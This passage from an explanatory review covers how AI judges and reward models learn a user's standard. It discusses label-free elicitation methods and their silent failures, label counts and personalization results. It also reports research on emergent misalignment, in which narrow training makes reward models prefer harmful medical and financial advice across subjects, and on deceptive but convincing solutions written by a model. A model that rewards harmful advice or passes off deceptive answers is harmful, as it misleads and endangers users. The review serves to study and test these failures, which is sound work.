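The theorem doesn't apply to ICM. A model can't predict the labels in an arbitrary set from one another, so mutual predictability rules out most such sets. But Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have a similar problem, because language models can also represent the beliefs of political groups, superstitious people and fictional characters. Labels based on any of these beliefs can be consistent and easy to predict.

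### Simpler methods and larger training sets

ICM's successes are weaker evidence because the benchmarks aren't hard to do well on without labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed this in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026). Using about 2,000 training examples, they measured how much of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompting with many true labels each method could close.

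Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap. They show the model what the task looks like, even though their labels can't convey the right answers. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of prompting with true labels, so good performance there is very weak evidence that a method has found the right labels.

A slightly more elaborate method, consistent bootstrapping, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The model makes zero-shot predictions, and a simple rule resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident prediction. Some of these predictions then become examples for the next round of labelling. Fine-tuning on the results closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuned models.

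With about 30,000 examples, training on true labels gained roughly another ten percentage points. The simple methods gained less, usually nothing, and some runs fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new in larger training runs, which it can't learn from its own labels. They didn't test ICM at that size.

They also found two problems with the original results. A stray space at the end of the prompt made Llama predict a number, which may have lowered the scores. On TruthfulQA, the consistency check used the true labels, because it required answers to the same question to share a label exactly when their true labels matched. For example, if four cities are all wrong answers to a question, a model that correctly labels one of them can use the check to get the other three right.

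When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered all 256 examples. A user would need true labels to know that accuracy had fallen, or to stop the search at its peak.

### Stress tests

Many of the same researchers then built harder tests. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026) used CCS, other probes, and bootstrapped prompting, a substitute for ICM that takes less compute. It also tested *easy-to-hard generalization*, which trains a probe on labelled examples of an easy task (saying which of two numbers is larger) and then applies it to a harder one.

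**Features more salient than truth.** The first test used pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong. When the prompt attributed a randomly chosen answer from the pair to a professor, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution had a smaller effect, usually changing accuracy by less than five points, and a different tense usually changed it by less than two.

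Naming the intended concept in the prompt often didn't help. Some methods, including the probe trained on easy examples, labelled political statements by political leaning instead of factual correctness. When the prompt asked which comments from a news site were sexually explicit, every label-free or easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

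These results somewhat overstate how well the label-free probes work without labels. A probe can separate two groups of statements without showing which group is true, so the researchers used true labels to choose the better direction. A real user would need at least a few labels for that step.

**Unbalanced data.** Dangerous behaviour is usually rare, so a training set may contain few or no examples of it. The second test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. Each method was scored by AUROC, the share of safe–malicious pairs it ranked correctly. When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, every method that learned from them scored 0.75 or less.

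The probe trained on number comparisons never used the unbalanced set, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model, where CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data. Easy examples can therefore help a great deal, but a good result with one model may not carry over to another.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the paper, attributes the low scores on balanced data partly to features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that sorted them by length would score near chance.

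**Questions without a correct answer.** The third test mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as whether the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method should give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political claims. If $G$ stands for the maths scores and $X$ for an equal mixture of both kinds, the measure of relative confidence is

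$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

Suppose correct solutions score 1, incorrect ones −1, and all political claims 0. The variance of $G$ is 1 and that of $X$ is one half, so the measure is 100%. If half of the political claims instead score 1 and the other half −1, the measure falls to 50%. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. Bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods mainly learned to separate politics from maths, partly because the mixture was artificial.

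Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies, combining many probes and training a probe on both labelled easy examples and unlabelled hard ones. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. For instance, one kind of combined probe avoided political leaning when the prompt asked about facts but failed on the news-site comments.

The tests are limited evidence about ICM because the researchers didn't run ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model. The models they tested, from the Llama 3.1 family, also answered without reasoning first. A stronger model that reasons might follow the prompt better, but it would still need a prompt that identifies the standard.

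### Tasks that people cannot check

Label-free methods are most attractive for work that people can't judge, and some evidence suggests that coherence can help with such work. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write both honest and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to difficult maths problems, then scored them with a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. The deceptive solutions scored higher under a likelihood rule, which the paper calls LLM-as-a-judge, but the honest ones scored higher when the score measured how much solutions to related problems made one another more likely. However, the standard was mathematical truth, which pretraining already gives models a good deal of information about, and GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request.

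Success of this kind is no evidence that ICM works for a standard that departs from the model's concepts. Suppose a laboratory uses ICM to decide which of two research plans is safer, but the model's concept of a safe plan is really that of a plan that sounds cautious. The search could return labels that are easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions, so $U$ would be high, as it would be if the model had the right concept. Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent, because without true labels the first sign of trouble may be a disaster.

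Wen and colleagues suggest that people still write the principles, that ICM label which response follows them better, and that people then check whether the model has understood the principles as intended. But the plans people can check are likely to be the simpler ones, and a simple plan that sounds cautious may well also be safe.

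## Training on target labels

If neither a written standard nor a model's own labels are enough, someone who holds the standard has to label pairs from the target task. These labels can serve as examples in the prompt, or as training data for the judge or for a separate model that predicts what a user wants.

### The fewest labels that could work

Suppose a user in the Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark cares about exactly one of its ten principles, such as persuasiveness, and wants responses either to follow it or to avoid it. That makes 20 possible standards. Each choice between two responses gives the judge one yes-or-no answer. Four answers can come out in only 16 ways, so they can't tell 20 standards apart. Five can come out in 32 ways. To identify any one of $K$ standards, a judge needs at least

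$$n \ge \log_2 K$$

error-free answers, and $\log_2 20$ is about 4.3.

Five labels are enough to identify a user's standard if someone designs the pairs well. Each principle needs its own pattern of which response follows it, such as A, A, B, A, B over the five pairs, and no pattern may be the reverse of another. A user who wants the principle followed then chooses those responses, and a user who wants it avoided chooses the others. With random pairs, where either response is equally likely to follow each principle, five labels identify the right standard only 56% of the time, eight 93%, and ten 98%.

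A developer who wants to serve every user has to learn the whole mapping from traits to principles. Ten traits can pair up with ten principles in $10!$ ways, and each link can point in either direction:

$$\log_2\big(10! \times 2^{10}\big) \approx 31.8$$

The developer needs at least 32 answers from users whose traits are already known. With well-designed pairs, matching traits to principles one trait at a time takes at most 35 answers, because a principle matched to one trait can be ruled out for the rest.

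The bound depends on how many standards are possible, not on how complicated the right one is. The reader who loved poems about the sun had a simple rule, but if the rule could be to want or avoid any one of 50,000 words, there are 100,000 possible rules, and finding the right one takes at least 17 labels. Knowing that some standards are more common than others lowers the average number needed.

Users' mistakes raise the minimum number of labels a judge needs. If users give the wrong answer 10% of the time, each label carries about 0.53 bits of information instead of one. The judge then needs at least about 8 labels for one user, and 60 for the whole mapping, to be nearly certain of the standard.

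### Label counts in practice

Some personalized judges are designed to need few labels from each user because they also learn from other people. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2026) trained a reward model that turns a user's earlier choices into a written description and scoring criteria. Averaging several scoring attempts and adding scores based on similar users' preferences improved its results by about 3%.

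Other researchers assume that more labels are available. In experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 100 or 150 training pairs for each user seen in the main training and 50 for each new user, which it describes as limited feedback. The per-author headline models needed even longer records to work well.

A judge that learns from examples in its prompt can also fail when a new user differs from everyone in its training data. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trained small models on synthetic users of two types and tested them on a third. Yes-or-no labels alone weren't enough for the models to adapt. Adding each user's decision times helped, presumably because people decide faster when their preference is strong. The result concerns learning from the prompt, so retraining the model on the new user's labels might still work.

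### When a few target examples are enough

People who already have a labelled dataset may want to add a few target examples instead of starting again. Clymer and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-30B by replacing 1%, 5%, 10% or 35% of the source data with target examples. At 1%, 6 of 650 examples came from the target.

For most shifts, those six examples greatly changed how the model judged the target. One such shift was sycophancy_mimicry, which tests whether a judge favours answers that pander to the user. The model did badly on it after training on ordinary requests and exam questions, and the six examples raised its accuracy sharply. However, the model may have learned to recognise the prompts that give away the correct answers in the flattery datasets, rather than to stop rewarding flattery.

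The outcome was different when the source data were alpaca_short, in which the shorter response always wins, and the target was alpaca_long, in which the longer one does. The model still preferred short responses when 10% of its training examples, or 65 pairs, came from the target. (One sentence in the paper lists alpaca_long among the shifts that six examples repaired, but the figure and the explanation beside it show that they didn't.)

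Clymer and colleagues suspect that the model memorised the exceptions. At 5%, a rule that always picks the shorter response is right on about 617 of the 650 training pairs. A model can keep that rule, memorise the other 33 answers and reach the near-zero training loss they observed, so the low loss would not reveal the problem.

Sixty-five labels would be plenty for the judge to tell "shorter wins" from "longer wins" if it trained on nothing else, but here it also trained on 585 labels for the opposite rule. If the old data contradict the target standard, it is therefore safer to train on the target labels alone or to state in each prompt which standard applies.

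### Inferring a preference and acting on it

In Arbitrary Preference Mapping, a system gets no labels from the user it serves. It gets two of the user's messages, which may show that the user is enthusiastic or anxious. It has to learn what such people want from 4,000 other users. During training, it can have a simulated user score any response. It is given the ten principles but not the traits or the mapping. Spohn and colleagues compared three ways of using this information.

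**Retrieval** finds the three training users who seem most similar to a new user. For each training user, a model has already written 20 responses to a request, one that follows each principle and one that avoids it, and the system has kept those with the best and worst scores. One version puts these three users' best and worst responses into the prompt as examples. The other finds similar users by comparing written summaries of how people write, then gives the model summaries of what those three users preferred.

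**A soft prompt** is a list of numbers that the model reads as if it were an extra word. A program turns the user's messages into numbers, which a trained layer converts into the soft prompt. Training updates this layer and a LoRA adapter on the main model together, using the best and worst responses as preference pairs.

**A router** explicitly predicts a label for each user. To create the training labels, the system takes each training user and, for each of ten principles, compares the scores of a response that follows the principle and one that avoids it. The user's label is the principle with the largest score difference, together with the direction of that difference. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the user's messages. If it predicts that a new user wants persuasion, the system tells the main model to be persuasive.

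The table shows the results for users with one active trait. The win-loss ratio is the number of users whose personalized response scored higher than an ordinary one, divided by the number for whom it scored lower. The gain is the average difference in score.

| Method | Qwen-3.5-27B: ratio | Gain | Llama-3.1-8B: ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.04 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
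| Retrieval with examples | 1.17 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Retrieval with summaries | 1.16 | 0.26 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| Soft prompt | not reported | not reported | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Router | 1.79 | 1.11 | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| True preference in the prompt | 2.88 | 1.93 | 1.64 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the model is told what the user wants, so any remaining failures come from acting on the preference rather than inferring it. With Qwen, the router achieved 58% of the gain from being given the true preference, so wrong predictions reduced its gain by 0.82 points. Llama gained only 1.00 point even with the true preference, so with a perfect classifier it would still gain less than Qwen did with the ordinary router.

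Even Qwen with the true preference lost about a quarter of the comparisons that weren't ties. An ordinary response sometimes suits a user by luck, and a short factual question leaves little room for style.

The other two methods don't separate these abilities as cleanly. With retrieval, the main model must infer the current user's preferences from those of three strangers, which Llama apparently couldn't do. The soft prompt has to learn both how to recognise the user and how to change the response from the same preference pairs. Spohn and colleagues add that the message encoder captures topic better than style.

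More information about the user helped the router. Its gain on Qwen was 0.76 with one message, 1.11 with two and 1.50 with four. More training users also helped. With 500 instead of 4,000, the gain was only 0.38. When the benchmark had two traits and two principles, and so only four possible preferences, the router did as well as the model that was told the answer.

The gain also depended on the kind of label. Comparing a response that follows a principle with one that avoids it gave the gain of 1.11. Scoring only the response that follows the principle, and measuring how far that score was from the middle of the scale, reduced the gain to 0.49. Training the classifier to predict all 20 scores increased the gain to 1.33, but people can't easily supply that many reliable scores.

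The router used 80,000 scores, from 20 responses for each of 4,000 users, while the counting bound requires a minimum of 32 yes-or-no answers. The bound assumes the users' traits are known, but the classifier had to learn to recognise them from two messages. The results may also overstate how well the trained methods work, because the same model supplied the scores in training and in the final test.

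These systems write responses, and Spohn and colleagues didn't test them as judges. But a judge could use the router's prediction as a written criterion, and customizable reward models can already follow such criteria.

Personalization lowered test scores even when the main model's weights stayed the same. With the router's style instructions, Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 81.0% to 70.5%, and its score on a test of age stereotypes fell from 92.9% to 78.8%. Using true preferences instead of predicted ones also lowered both scores, by 6 and 8 points, so wrong predictions can't be the whole cause.

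### When training on one subject changes others

Training the judge itself can have much larger side effects. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, started with two strong open 8-billion-parameter reward models. Before the experiment, neither scored harmful advice above sound advice on any of 799 test pairs covering eight subjects, from medicine to home repairs.

They then trained each model on 1,000 pairs from one subject, medicine or finance, with the harmful response labelled as the winner. In one medical pair, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever. The sound response says a doctor should see her that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to hospital.

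The Llama-based model preferred harmful advice in 86.0% of pairs on the seven other subjects after the medical training, and in 97.3% after the financial training. Each set of labels covered only one subject, but the model's preferences reversed in all of them. The medically trained model, however, chose the harmful response in every pair about home safety but in only 55% of pairs about relationships.

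Puri and Prakash also trained a control model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both responses were sound and the politer one won. These are the results for the Llama-based model:

| Test | Before | Medical harm | Financial harm | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice preferred, eight subjects | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| Harmful response preferred, open-ended questions | 0.5% | 16.9% | 36.9% | 0.1% |
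| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 83.8% | 78.5% | 79.0% | not reported |

A developer who checked only RewardBench 2 would have seen a drop of about five points. Both damaged models still scored higher than the undamaged Qwen-based model, which scored 77.9%.

The smaller effect on open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, suggests that the models didn't learn to prefer harm in general. They lost 7 and 11 points on the safety part of RewardBench 2 but still mostly chose correctly. The reversal probably spread more easily because the training pairs and the eight-subject test had the same format, in which someone describes a situation and asks for advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that language models misbehaved significantly less when researchers rewrote their harmful training data as coding tasks instead of advice, keeping the content the same.

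This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is known as *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a model can learn to misbehave on the narrow task alone, but misbehaving in general is a more stable and efficient solution. In the reward models, "prefer harmful advice" may have been easier to learn than "prefer harmful advice about medicine and sound advice about everything else", and no training pair showed that preferences on other subjects should stay the same.

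### Harmless reversals

The teacher who wants plausible wrong options for a test also needs a judge that reverses the usual order, but her purpose is harmless. Puri and Prakash's result shows that such a reversal could spread to her other requests, but not that it will. Their main experiments reversed a preference about harm, and the model may connect harm across subjects in a way it doesn't connect quiz answers.

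The politeness control doesn't settle the question either, because the original model had little preference to reverse. It preferred the politer response in 40% of the pairs. A real test would need to reverse a harmless preference that the model held strongly.

Even so, the control raised the share of pairs in which the model preferred harmful advice from zero to 9.5%, and to 19.4% when Puri and Prakash trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. The model may have learned to reward hedging rather than politeness. The politer responses also hedged more, were 29% longer and gave fewer specifics, and the harmful responses in the test hedged more than the sound ones.

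The control model's average lead for sound advice over harmful advice also shrank, from 37 points to 3. Relative to its variation from pair to pair, the lead fell from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3, so more pairs ended up close to the point where the verdict flips. Shrinking every score by the same factor would not have done this, and the rankings would have stayed the same. Accuracy on most subjects barely reflected the weaker lead.

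The closest evidence on harmless reversals comes from language models that write responses. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and other areas. Nothing in the training data was harmful, yet 15.9% of the model's answers to a standard set of unrelated questions were misaligned. Training on popular tastes had a notably smaller effect, so expressing opinions can't be the main cause.

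The size of this effect is uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the experiment with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and classified 5.88% of coherent responses as misaligned. When they scored the same responses with different judges and cutoffs, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

Preventing the spread can also weaken the training's intended effect. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested a combined defence on models trained on Woodruff's data, mixing in examples of the model describing itself and adding a special instruction to the training prompts. The defence was very effective against misalignment, but the models also learned fewer of the unpopular tastes. They still learned some, even when the extra examples amounted to a third of the original data.

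The teacher can avoid the problem by leaving the judge unchanged and flipping its verdicts, as long as it ranks her options in exactly the wrong order. If she has to train the judge, she can put the new preference in a LoRA adapter and switch the adapter off for other work. The original weights stay the same, so the side effects are limited to requests where she uses the adapter.

### Checking what the judge learned

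Testing a trained judge requires three sets of pairs, all kept out of training. Suppose the law-firm partner has labelled 100 pairs of memos and preferred the shorter memo in 95 of them. In the other five, the shorter memo left out a deadline.

1. **New pairs from the target task.** The partner labels another random sample, and the trained judge's accuracy should rise well above that of the untrained judge. But a judge that always picks the shorter memo will score about 95% here, so a high score doesn't show that it has learned about deadlines.

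2. **Ordinary pairs that should not change.** These come from other tasks the judge will handle, and should include some in the same format as the training pairs, where side effects are most likely. If the memos taught the judge to prefer short texts, some pairs should have a short answer that omits a safety warning. The partner's firm can run the judge on the same pairs before and after training and compare both the verdicts and the margins. If none of 100 verdicts changes, the true rate of change could still be almost 4%.

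3. **Pairs in which the cue and the standard disagree.** Random samples contain too few of these, so someone has to find or write them. Twenty pairs in which only the longer memo mentions the deadline would be enough to expose the simple rule, which would get every one of them wrong. The set should also include longer memos that add nothing useful, in case the judge has learned to pick the longer memo whenever it sees a date.

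If the judge fails on the third set, the partner should label more pairs of that kind. Another hundred ordinary memos would mostly repeat cases the judge already gets right, and a model can memorise a few exceptions without changing its general rule, as happened with alpaca_long. If results on the second set change, adding ordinary pairs to the training data may help, but the first and third sets then need retesting because the added pairs can outweigh the partner's labels.
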